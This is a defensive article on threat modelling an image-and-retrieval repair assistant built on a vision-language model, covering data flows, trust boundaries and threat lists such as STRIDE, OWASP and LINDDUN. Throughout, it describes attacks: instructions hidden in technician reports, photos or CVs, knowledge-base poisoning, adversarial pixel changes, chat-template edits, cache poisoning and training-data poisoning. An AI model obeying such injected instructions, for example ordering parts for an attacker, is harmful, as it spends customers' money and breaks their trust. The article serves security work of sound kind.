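# Threat modelling for a deployed image-and-retrieval AI application

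## How an image-and-retrieval application works, and what threat modelling asks

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what a system does, what could go wrong with it, what its makers should do about it and whether that is enough. The written result is called a threat model. Security engineers developed the method for ordinary software, where the same input normally gives the same result. An application built around an AI model can give different results for the same input, and if it also accepts pictures and searches a document store, outsiders have several ways to get material to the model.

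The application takes an image and a question, then searches a knowledge base of stored documents and images for material that matches the question. For instance, an appliance-repair assistant could receive a photograph of a washing machine's display and a question about the code on it. The application adds the retrieved material to the input of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces a written answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that RAG lets developers change the information a system uses without retraining the model. Anyone else who can write to the knowledge base can also change that information.

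### One request, from upload to trace

The photograph arrives as a compressed file, usually a JPEG or PNG. Ordinary code decodes it into a grid of pixels, resizes the grid and rescales the colour values. In the Transformers library, which many openly released models run on, a component called the processor does the resizing and rescaling. The processor outputs numbered text fragments ("input ids") and pixel values, according to *Processors* in Hugging Face's documentation for the library.

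How much image detail survives depends on the model. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) distinguishes models that resize every image to one fixed size from models that work at or near the original resolution. Google's Gemma 3 is in the first group. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 square patches and averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain. A token is the unit of input a language model processes. A text token is a word or part of one, and a visual token is a list of numbers that summarises a region of the image. A photograph of 3,072 by 2,304 pixels has to shrink to the same 896 by 896, so about nine original pixels go into each new one, and small print can vanish.

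Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, belongs to the second group. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder that turns image patches into numerical features, a small "merger" network that compresses each two-by-two block of features into one token, and a language model. Each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, so one token covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates the token count as height times width divided by (16 × 16 × 4), which gives 784 tokens for an 896-by-896 image. The larger photograph would yield 6,912. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that the count has changed in small steps with input size in every version from Qwen2-VL onward. A tester therefore has to know which version of a picture reached the model, because the person who uploaded it saw a different one.

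The merger gives visual tokens the same form as text tokens so that the language model can process both together. The Qwen Team first trained the merger alone, on about 67 billion tokens that included captioned pictures and text-recognition data, and later used some 30 million more samples for text recognition. The model needs text recognition to read an error code off a display, and it can read any other sentence in the photograph equally well. A filter that scans the text of the prompt will miss those sentences because they never exist as typed characters. An attacker can also alter a model's output without using words, through an adversarial perturbation, which is a set of small, computed pixel changes often too faint for a person to notice.

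While the image goes through these steps, the application searches its knowledge base. An embedding model converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar items lie close together. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) shows how one model can do this for text, images and mixtures of the two: its developers took a vision-language model, removed the part that produces words and kept the internal numbers at the last token, 2,048 of them in the smaller version and 4,096 in the larger. The application has embedded every stored entry in advance. It now compares the question's vector q with each entry's vector d, commonly by cosine similarity:

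cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the vectors, each length being the square root of the sum of squares. A result of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. With two numbers per vector the arithmetic fits on a napkin. Let the question be q = (4, 3), whose length is 5, and let the knowledge base hold three entries:

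| Entry | Vector | q · d | Length of d | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 5) | 63 | 13 | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 |
| B | (3, 4) | 24 | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| C | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Top-k retrieval sorts the entries by score and keeps the k highest. With k = 2, the application fetches A and B but not C. If someone adds a fourth entry at (8, 6), its cosine with the question is 50/50 = 1, so it ranks first and replaces B in the top two. The score measures how close an entry is to the question and does not depend on who wrote the entry or whether it is true.

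Knowledge-base poisoning means adding or altering stored entries so that retrieval supplies false or hostile content. NIST's glossary uses "poisoning attacks" only for interference with a model's training, yet the same document lists knowledge-base poisoning among the attacks on a running system. Unlike poisoned training data, which changes the model itself, a poisoned entry leaves the model files unchanged, and retrieval stops supplying it once the team finds and deletes it.

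Code then joins everything into one input: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages, the user's question, any earlier turns of the conversation and the image. Hugging Face's *Multimodal processors* explains that the text contains a placeholder for the image, which the processor replaces with the pattern of image tokens the model expects. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats the code that joins these inputs as a security boundary, because unwritten assumptions about which content to trust build up there.

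The model reads the whole sequence in one parallel pass and then produces its answer one token at a time. The application may then display the answer or, if the output contains a request to use a tool, such as a parts catalogue or an ordering system, run that request. NIST warns about output that fills in part of a web page or forms a command that runs with no person checking it.

Finally, the application stores a trace, which records one request's prompt, image, retrieved passages, tool calls and output. The trace therefore includes a copy of whatever the customer photographed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. He reasons that attackers usually need several attempts to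 get an attack right, so failed tool calls may give early warning.

### The files that make up a model

A team that runs an open-weight model downloads a folder of files, although people speak of "the model" as one object. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct Files* lists the files in that folder for an older relative of Qwen3-VL. Qwen's listing for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct shows the chat template as a separate file.

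| Part | Files and sizes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | two `.safetensors` files, 3.7 and 3.3 GB, with an index of 63.9 KB | hold the numbers learned in training; the index records which file contains which weights |
| Configuration | `config.json`, 1.3 KB | sets the architecture, such as the number and width of layers |
| Generation settings | `generation_config.json`, 243 bytes | sets defaults for choosing each next token, including how much randomness to allow |
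| Image-preprocessing settings | `preprocessor_config.json`, 353 bytes | sets image size limits, patch size and colour scaling |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, 6.7 MB, and three companion files | splits text into tokens and numbers them |
| Chat template | `chat_template.json`, 5.5 KB (Qwen3-VL-2B) | turns a list of messages into one sequence with role markers |

An adapter is an optional, much smaller set of weights, trained for a particular task, that the software loads on top of the main weights. PaddleNLP's list contains no adapters, which is normal for a base release. Teams tend to add them later, sometimes from another supplier.

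Nearly all the bytes in a model package are weights, but the small files can also change how the application behaves. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct / preprocessor_config.json* is 390 bytes long and sets lower and upper limits on image size of 65,536 and 16,777,216. The fields are labelled "edges", but the software treats the values as total pixel counts, equal to 256 × 256 and 4,096 × 4,096. If someone lowers the upper limit, the application shrinks every large photograph before the model receives it, with no error message. This file comes from a user's re-upload of Qwen's model, and the upload note records a changed setting elsewhere in the package. Such repackaged copies are common, and most are harmless.

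The chat template should be checked just as carefully. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models trained from the same base that expect different markers around a user's message. With the wrong markers, performance drops drastically. A template is also a small program, written in the templating language Jinja, and someone who edits it can insert a sentence into every prompt without changing the weights. Model-file substitution means replacing or altering any file that determines the model's behaviour, so it includes template edits, which a check on the weights alone would not catch.

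### Why the model has no border between instructions and data

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they work on. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname using SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If its code pastes the visitor's text straight into the query, a visitor can change what the query does by typing fragments of SQL in the surname box. This failure of separation is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The code sends the database a query with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately as a value to compare. The database works out the query's structure without the surname, so it cannot run anything the visitor types as a command.

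A prompt has no such gap, because the developer's instructions, the retrieved pages and the user's question all end up in one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole of it. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction. Prompt injection occurs when untrusted content makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the content arrives through a document, a web page or other third-party material, such as the CV in this example.

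A chat template uses special markers to label the system prompt and the user's message. The markers help, and a well-configured tokenizer can stop a visitor from forging them. But the model usually follows the system prompt because it was trained on many conversations in which the text after a system marker governed the reply, and no parser enforces that pattern. Hugging Face describes the finished conversation as "still just a sequence of tokens". That sequence also includes any instruction in a retrieved passage and any sentence in a photograph.

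NIST calls the flaw behind prompt injection similar to the one behind SQL injection, while David C considers the comparison dangerous. They disagree less than it seems, because NIST is describing the cause, untrusted data that acts as instruction, while David C is worried about the fix. Engineers who remember that parameterised queries solved SQL injection may expect an equivalent for prompt injection. He thinks it "very possible" that none will ever come, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". This matters for design because training a model to prioritise system instructions, or marking retrieved text as data, makes injection harder but doesn't give the guarantee that a database engine does.

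### The four questions, and a component that behaves differently each time

Adam Shostack organises threat modelling around four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he asks readers not to rephrase them because he worked out the wording over about eight years.

Teams usually answer the question "What are we working on?" with a diagram, though a whiteboard sketch is enough. Shostack says "working on" instead of "building" because "building" tends to lead teams to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are hard to change. A team adding a tool this month models that tool and the parts of the system it interacts with. Microsoft adds that the answer has to describe the system as it actually operates, which may differ from the design documents.

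The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad. Lists such as STRIDE, a mnemonic for common kinds of threat, can help people answer it, but people can take part without knowing any. The question also covers failures that involve no attacker. For example, a customer can be harmed by mistaking a confident wrong answer for expert advice.

Shostack asks "What are we going to do about it?", and a team can answer by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it. His example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. Securing the pictures is a heavy burden and the company never uses them again, so the sensible response is to stop collecting them. A team whose application continually takes in photographs should consider that option early, because attackers can't steal pictures from the application if it doesn't keep them.

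The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram and some threats existed, and later expanded to include whether the work was effective and worth the effort. Shostack's colleagues on the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* changed the wording to "a good enough job". He sees how this could help beginners but objects that "good enough" is hard to assess. The objection is fair, but a team about to release an application still has to settle on some standard, and a probabilistic component makes that harder.

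At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software typically draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same photograph and question can therefore produce a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. A single trial has a 95% chance of missing an attack that works one time in twenty. If one request in ten thousand goes wrong, an application with ten thousand requests a day should expect about one such failure daily. Microsoft therefore asks teams to consider ranges of behaviour, including rare but severe outcomes. Turning the randomness down makes repeated runs agree more often, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can reword the text or crop the picture differently and try again.

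Shostack (2026, *PHANTOM-B*) keeps the four questions unchanged for systems with language models, but he concedes that engineers may struggle to reproduce an output they want to debug and that the best available defences are probabilistic. Accepting a risk has long been one of his four responses, so Microsoft overstates how much AI differs when it says that traditional practice assumes teams can remove risks completely. The new difficulty is that the remaining risk often has no identifiable bug for a team to fix.

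Much of the application is still ordinary code, and the old expectations hold there. A check that rejects any tool call outside a fixed list is a deterministic control, which means its effect does not depend on the model's judgement. An instruction in the system prompt that forbids the same calls only makes them less likely. The team can test the check by looking for any call that gets past it, but to test the instruction, they have to measure how often the model ignores it and decide what rate is acceptable.

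## Drawing the system and marking who controls each input

Teams usually answer the question "What are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters a system, which programs change it, where the system stores it and who receives it. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the basic elements as external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data pass from a party with less authority to a component with more. Shostack argues that such diagrams need no new symbols for language models. That seems right, but the team still has to decide which existing symbol to use for the model.

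### A published example from healthcare

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) diagrams a medical assistant for patients and doctors. The diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and thirty-three data flows. A web application receives the user's question. An orchestrator plans the work, fetches patient records and calls outside services for translation, medical knowledge and data analysis. A language model on the organisation's own servers writes the answer. The diagram also includes parts that no patient sees. An outside repository supplies new model versions, a deployment process puts them in a model store, and a monitoring process writes performance data and logs to another store.

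They drew the model as a process, which affected the threats they considered because their method, STRIDE, assigns threats by type of element. For a data store, it covers tampering, repudiation (someone denying an action), information disclosure and denial of service. For a process, it adds spoofing, such as an attacker impersonating the component that sends the model its prompts, and elevation of privilege, such as the model gaining access to records it should not reach.

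Nagaraja and Bahsi define eight boundaries: around the user, the patient-record platform, the outside services, the orchestrator, the model, the outside repository, model management and the logs. They treat every flow across a boundary as suspect and mostly skip what lies inside one. This saves a lot of work, but it makes the results depend on where they draw the boundaries. Their medical knowledge base is an outside service, so they count it as untrusted. A repair company keeps its knowledge base on its own servers, so a team that copied the healthcare boundaries could easily treat outside technicians' writing as trusted. The study also leaves out over-reliance on wrong answers, which a threat model for a repair assistant needs to cover.

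### The repair assistant, flow by flow

In the example repair assistant, retrieval searches manuals written by staff and repair reports, with photos, sent in by outside technicians. A self-hosted open-weight model answers in Markdown, a text format with simple marks for headings, links and images. The model can also call ordinary code to look up the customer's order or to order a part. The application sends a trace of each request to an outside monitoring service.

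iFixit's *Introducing FixBot* describes a similar product already on the market. This repair helper accepts customers' photos, finds parts, and searches 125,000 repair guides, a question forum and PDF manuals. iFixit also invites readers to write guides and upload missing service manuals, so outsiders supply some of what the helper retrieves.

AWS recommends diagrams that follow the critical flows "from request to response". The table below also covers flows that begin before any request, such as the delivery of model files, and one that continues after the response. "Who can write to it" includes people who can change the content indirectly. "Authority gained" means what the content can influence once it arrives.

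| Source | Who can write to it | Transformation | Destination | Authority gained | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's photo | Anyone who opens the page | Code decodes, resizes and caches it | Prompt assembly, then model server | Can steer the answer and tool requests | Upload; prompt assembly |
| Customer's question | Anyone who opens the page | Embedding model turns a copy into a vector | Retriever and prompt assembly | Selects stored entries; can steer the answer and tool requests | Upload; prompt assembly |
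| Staff manuals | Staff authors | Code splits and embeds them | Knowledge base | Can inform answers to any customer | None |
| Repair reports and photos | Anyone with a technician account | Code splits and embeds them | Knowledge base | Can inform answers to any customer | Contribution |
| Retrieved passages and photos | Staff and technicians | Retriever ranks them; code inserts the top k | Prompt assembly | Can steer the answer and tool requests | Prompt assembly |
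| System prompt | Developers | Chat template adds role markers | Prompt assembly | Sets the intended behaviour | None |
| Model files and software packages | Suppliers; anyone who can write to the model store | Deployment script downloads and loads them | Model server | Files shape every answer; package code runs with the server's permissions | Supply |
| Tool request | The model, and so anyone whose content is in the prompt | Code parses and checks it | Order system | Can read an order or spend money | Tool |
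| Order details | Order system; customers, through delivery notes | Code formats them as text | Prompt assembly | Can steer the answer and further tool requests | Prompt assembly |
| Markdown answer | The model, and so anyone whose content is in the prompt | Web page converts it to HTML | Customer's browser | Can show links and load outside images | Display |
| Trace | Everyone above | Code packages and sends it | Monitoring service | Puts strangers' text and photos on staff screens | Monitoring |

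At the display boundary, a technician may have influenced what appears in the user's browser, which holds a login session. This boundary is easy to overlook because the answer goes back to the person who asked. At the monitoring boundary, customers' data leave the company, and an employee with much more access views text that a stranger typed.

Prompt assembly is a trust boundary, though it may be only a dozen lines of code with no login or network connection to mark it. Until those lines join everything into one sequence, the application can still check who wrote each part. Suppose a customer asks why a washing machine won't drain, and retrieval returns a report in which a technician has hidden an instruction to order a particular pump. The technician can't open the customer's account, but the model can act on it through the ordering tool. Prompt assembly therefore passes text from someone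 with no authority over the account to a component that has some.

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* similarly recommends changing the functions a model can use according to the data in its prompt. In the repair assistant, code would remove the ordering tool whenever the prompt contained a technician's report. Taken literally, this would disable ordering in most conversations, since most questions will match some report. The company could instead let the model suggest a part and have the customer press a button to order it.

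### What to protect, and what the assistant must never do

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* counts user trust, the correctness of responses and the integrity of an agent's actions as assets, alongside data privacy. For the repair assistant, the list would be:

- the physical safety of the customer and anyone else in the home;
- correct advice, including part numbers and when to call an engineer;
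- customers' photos, addresses and order histories;
- customers' money;
- credentials, such as login sessions and the keys to the order system and monitoring service;
- unaltered system prompts, knowledge-base entries and model files;
- traces, which the team will need as evidence after an incident;
- a working service at a tolerable computing cost;
- customers' trust.

Safety and correctness need separate entries. A wrong part number may cost the customer only a return parcel, whereas accurate instructions for reaching the capacitor in a microwave oven could kill an untrained reader. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and asks them to decide early which actions a system should never take. Three rules would suit this one:

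1. The assistant never places an order until the logged-in customer has confirmed the part, price and delivery address on a page that ordinary code produces.
2. It never gives one customer's photos or order details to another.
3. It never tells a customer to bypass a safety device or to open an appliance that is still plugged in.

The rule on orders applies a recommendation by the French and German cybersecurity agencies to keep critical decisions under human supervision, from *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (ANSSI, 2026). Ordinary code can enforce this rule completely. Code can also largely keep customers' data apart, provided the order lookup takes the customer's identity from the login session and ignores any name or number the model supplies. The safety rule is much harder to enforce because it depends on the meaning of free text. Microsoft advises teams to rethink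 a feature if they can't defend it without unacceptable harm. The company could drop microwaves and gas appliances from the service.

### Four attackers, by access

It is hard to guess who might want to attack a repair assistant, but the table shows what each kind of access would allow.

An attacker posing as an anonymous customer can upload any file, type any question, read the answer and try again hundreds of times. They can't edit the knowledge base, and they see the system prompt only if the model repeats it. They may want somebody else's order details, free use of the model, or a screenshot of dangerous advice under the company's logo.

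To contribute a report, a technician needs an account or another technician's password. The report stays in the knowledge base and can affect strangers weeks later. Its writer can't choose who will ask, but can word the report to match a common question. The motive could be as ordinary as winning customers for a parts shop.

The supplier of a model or package can affect every request, but gets the chance only when the team installs something. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the flow from the model repository as infrequent and periodic. Altered weights change the answers. A hostile package can do more, because it runs code on the server and may be able to read the credentials there. The danger is the same if an attacker steals an honest supplier's account.

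An insider with log access, whether at the company or the monitoring service, can read customers' photos and full prompts without breaking into anything. An insider who can also edit the logs can remove evidence. Nagaraja and Bahsi list log manipulation as a way to conceal malicious prompts.

These attackers can also help one another. Someone who reads traces learns how customers phrase their questions, which is useful to a technician who wants a hostile report to rank first.

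### If a provider ran the model

Nagaraja and Bahsi considered how their diagram would change if the hospital called a provider's model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The model would become an external entity, and their main concerns would be impersonation and missing records of who did what. For example, an attacker might steal the API key or redirect requests to a fake copy of the service. However, setup would be easier, and the provider would keep the model up to date.

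For the repair assistant, the changes would be these:

| Part of the diagram | With a provider's API | What to ask the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of model files | The boundary moves to the provider | Which exact version answers, and will you announce changes? |
| Model store and server | They disappear from the team's diagram | Who can alter the model or its settings? |
| Image preparation and caches | Part of the work moves to the provider | What image size reaches the model? Do clients share a cache? |
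| Prompt sent to the model | It crosses a new boundary, out of the company | How long do you keep prompts and photos, who can read them, and do you train on them? |
| Contribution, prompt assembly, tools, display | They stay where they were | Nothing; these remain the team's job |

Shostack applies the same list of language-model threats whether the caller or a provider runs the model. A hosted model can follow an instruction in a technician's report just as a local one can. But with a hosted model, the photos also leave the company with every request, and teams may miss this. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a small firm whose reporting system used Azure OpenAI, a hosted service. One of the firm's developers said of leakage through cloud APIs, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own."

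Nagaraja and Bahsi leave poisoned training data to service-level agreements with the model's supplier, but a team that self-hosts open weights usually gets a licence and no such agreement. The team then has to accept the risk or do its own checks for damage. Later changes to the model can add to the risk. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) returns to the healthcare assistant and allows for fine-tuning, which their earlier analysis excluded, and this adds to the threats considered. A repair company that adds an adapter should redraw its supply flow for the same reason.

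### Common drawing errors

Shostack describes a student who called a language model's diagram "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had already discussed why they matter. Most omissions are harder to spot. For example, a diagram with one arrow from "customer photo" to "model" leaves out the resizing step, so nobody thinks to inspect the resized picture that the model receives.

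Caches are left out of drawings because they exist only to save time. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, identifies images by a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-46722*, versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.9.0 computed the hash from the raw pixel bytes without the width and height. An image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 could therefore get the same hash if their bytes matched, and the server could retrieve the wrong cached entry. Debian warns of possible data leakage, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* adds that an attacker could poison the cache. If the team draws the cache as a store that every customer can write to, someone is likely to ask how it keeps customers' images separate, although the diagram would not reveal the faulty hash itself.

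Teams also leave monitoring out of the diagram, perhaps because it doesn't help produce the answer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists tampering with telemetry (the measurements and logs a system sends out) as a way to poison a live application, and compromised model registries as a way to poison a model.

Analysts can miss model supply even when they use a method designed for AI. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three such methods to the small firm's system, which had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities. They found data poisoning with all three methods and prompt injection with two, but did not find a supply-chain threat with any of them. The researchers attribute the gap to the methods, whose threat catalogues and drawing symbols did not cover items such as third-party libraries. The choice of flows probably contributed,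 because the ones they analysed carried emails, customer records and reports, and none carried a model or a software package. The study covered a single case, and the researchers matched the threats to categories themselves. Even so, a team can avoid the same gap by adding one row to its table.

Labelling a box "internal documents" is probably the most damaging error in a diagram of the repair assistant. The company owns the database, so the label looks accurate, but it gives a report from a technician account created last week the same standing as a manual that staff engineers checked. iFixit's upload page shows that even "manuals" can be too broad a label, since a reader may have supplied the PDF. The team should draw staff manuals and outside reports as separate stores, or attach the writer's identity to each entry and keep it attached as the text is split, embedded and retrieved. If that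 information is missing when the code assembles the prompt, the code cannot determine when to withdraw the ordering tool.

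## Listing the abuse cases and ranking them

Once the diagram is finished, the team can answer Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" in a register, a numbered list of abuse cases. Each abuse case describes one concrete scenario, stating who attacks, which input they use, what they want and what harm results. People who write a register from memory tend to repeat attacks they have read about recently, so most teams also work from a published list of threats.

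Shostack recommends that teams use his list to prompt ideas rather than to categorise threats. A prompt helps someone get from a general threat to a specific one in the system they are modelling. Sorting threats into categories can start arguments about where each one belongs, and those arguments don't make the system safer. His advice applies to the other lists too.

### STRIDE, one element at a time

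STRIDE, the method used in the healthcare study, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The table applies it to four elements of the repair assistant.

| Element | Type | Threats to consider | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside technician | External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | Someone logs in with a technician's stolen password |
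| Image decoder | Process | All six | A malformed photo makes the decoder run the uploader's code |
| Knowledge base | Data store | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone with a stolen database password rewrites a staff manual |
| Trace on its way to the monitoring service | Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone on the network reads customers' photos |

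STRIDE works well for the ordinary software around the model but is weaker on the knowledge base. Its "tampering" category suggests changing data without permission, but a technician who submits a false report through the proper form has permission, so an analyst working quickly could miss that flow. STRIDE also has no category for a wrong answer that nobody caused on purpose.

### Two lists applied to the model server

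Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as a counterpart to STRIDE for the parts of a system that involve a language model. He still applies STRIDE to the whole system. The table applies both lists to the server that runs the repair assistant's vision-language model.

| List | Threat | What the team could write down |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing | A program other than the prompt-assembly code sends prompts to the server |
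| STRIDE | Tampering | Someone replaces the chat template |
| STRIDE | Repudiation | Nobody can show which model version gave a disputed answer |
| STRIDE | Information disclosure | A shared cache supplies data from another customer's photo |
| STRIDE | Denial of service | One enormous image uses up the memory |
| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege | The model uses a tool on behalf of someone who has no right to use it |
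| PHANTOM-B | Prompt injection | A sentence in a report or photo makes the model request an order |
| PHANTOM-B | Hallucination | The model invents a part number |
| PHANTOM-B | Anthropomorphisation | Developers forbid dangerous advice in the system prompt and expect the model to obey as an employee would |
| PHANTOM-B | Non-explainability | After an injury, the company can't explain why the model gave its advice |
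| PHANTOM-B | Training issues | The model learned a bad repair from posts in its training data |
| PHANTOM-B | Over-reliance | The company lets the model order parts with no check because checking costs money |
| PHANTOM-B | Missing security engineering | The server accepts requests from any computer in the office |
| PHANTOM-B | Biases | The model gives worse advice about customers' homes in some countries than in others |

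STRIDE and PHANTOM-B overlap at prompt injection. In STRIDE, an analyst could reach it through elevation of privilege, because the model does something for a technician that the technician's account doesn't allow. But the analyst would make that connection only if they already knew that text can steer a model. PHANTOM-B names the threat outright. But a team that used only PHANTOM-B would have only one item, "missing security engineering", to lead it to the cache, the chat template and the oversized image. Shostack calls that item a catch-all, and in practice it means using STRIDE as well.

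Several PHANTOM-B items concern the judgement of the people who build or use the system. Under anthropomorphisation, Shostack wonders whether writing "Do not do X" in a prompt adds weight to X and makes the model more likely to do it. He offers no evidence, but a team can test this on its own prompt. Under non-explainability, he warns that a model asked to explain an earlier answer will make up something plausible. Investigators therefore need stored traces, even though storing them creates a privacy problem.

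For training issues, Shostack cites 2025 research by Souly and colleagues in which roughly 250 documents were enough to poison models across a wide range of sizes. The company can't change the training data of a model it downloads, but it can consider the risk when choosing one.

Someone working from either list could easily miss a false repair report that contains no instructions, because the technician had permission to submit it, the model didn't learn it in training, and it involves no prompt injection. They could also easily miss a photo with an adversarial perturbation.

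### Catalogues of known attacks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its top-ten lists of security risks, published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August (OWASP, 2026). According to an SC Media article produced with the project, prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Supply chain is fourth, and data and model poisoning is fifth. Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing) is sixth, misinformation is seventh, and hidden context exposure, which covers leaks of instructions that users aren't meant to see, is eighth. Vector and embedding weaknesses are ninth, and improper output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it, is last.

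Respan, a company that sells testing tools, suggests naming the feature that makes each risk reachable. If the team can't find such a feature, either the risk is out of scope or the diagram is incomplete. In the repair assistant, retrieval makes vector and embedding weaknesses reachable. Respan notes that many such attacks succeed without any instructions in the retrieved text, so this category covers the false report. The perturbed photo fits, awkwardly, under prompt injection, which OWASP defines to include any input, readable or not, that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

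Each risk identifier needs its edition year beside it. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so someone reading an old test report can easily look up the wrong risk.

The list of ten also leaves out some threats, such as a bug in an image decoder, which has no entry of its own and fits, at best, under supply chain. The 2026 edition mainly treats the model as a component inside an application. OWASP covers models that act through tools in a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, announced in December 2025. The repair assistant can order parts, so its team should read both lists.

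ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, catalogues attacks on AI systems by tactic and technique. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique is a way of doing it. Shostack rates ATLAS as highly detailed but says it takes a lot of effort to learn and use. He also says most of its tactics overlap with those in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. ATLAS is probably more useful to a small company for breaking a known abuse case into stages than for finding new ones. It gives little help with harm that involves no attacker, because it is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour.

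The NIST taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this taxonomy, the perturbed photo is an evasion attack, which alters an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker's knowledge is especially relevant here because the repair assistant runs an open-weight model, so an attacker can download the same weights and prepare a photo without sending the company any requests. The taxonomy is about machine learning, so the order system and the web page still need an element-by-element search.

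### LINDDUN and the customer's privacy

LINDDUN is a method for finding privacy threats. Its name comes from linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. The team can apply it to the same diagram, and the flow that carries traces to the monitoring service is a good place to start:

- Linking: an employee matches photos of the same kitchen from several conversations.
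- Identifying: a letter on the worktop shows the customer's name.
- Non-repudiation: a trace proves that the customer opened the appliance, and the company uses it to refuse a warranty claim.
- Detecting: an outsider learns that a household has contacted the service at all, even without seeing the conversation.
- Data disclosure: the monitoring service receives the whole photo when an error code would have been enough.
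- Unawareness: customers don't know that another company receives their pictures.
- Non-compliance: the company keeps traces for longer than the law allows.

LINDDUN counts it as a threat when someone can't deny what they did, which is the reverse of the repudiation threat in STRIDE. The company needs to consider both, because the trace that helps it investigate a hostile technician can also be used against an ordinary customer.

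Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues point out in *PriMod4AI* that LINDDUN does not cover two privacy attacks on AI models. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a person's data was used in training. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs sensitive details from a model's outputs. Both become pressing for the repair company if it trains an adapter on customers' photos. The researchers also warn that embeddings, which the company already stores, can disclose personal information.

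Savaliya and colleagues' software combines LINDDUN with a collection of AI privacy attacks drawn from about 30 sources. It gives a language model one data flow at a time, along with the seven most relevant fragments from LINDDUN and the attack collection. For a flow that carried biometric data, the output included unencrypted transfer, from LINDDUN, and the reconstruction of facial traits from stored embeddings, from the attack collection. They tested the software on two AI systems and report consistent results across models. Two models can still overlook the same threat, so someone who knows the system has to check the list.

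### What OWASP's ranking can say about frequency

OWASP based earlier editions of its list on practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, it also used incident records. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying there were 7,714 incidents, drawn from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. In its own announcement, OWASP refers only to "thousands of real-world incidents".

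The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that a single noisy year of incident data could not outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record, and came second and third overall. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and finished seventh. Prompt injection came first, although it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts.

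Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may well be right, but the low count doesn't establish it, because there would also be few reports if few attackers tried, if victims didn't notice their data leaving, or if companies fixed the problem quietly. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely installed products, so there may be no obvious place to report an injection that worked against one company's assistant. By contrast, a person who receives a wrong answer can often see the error.

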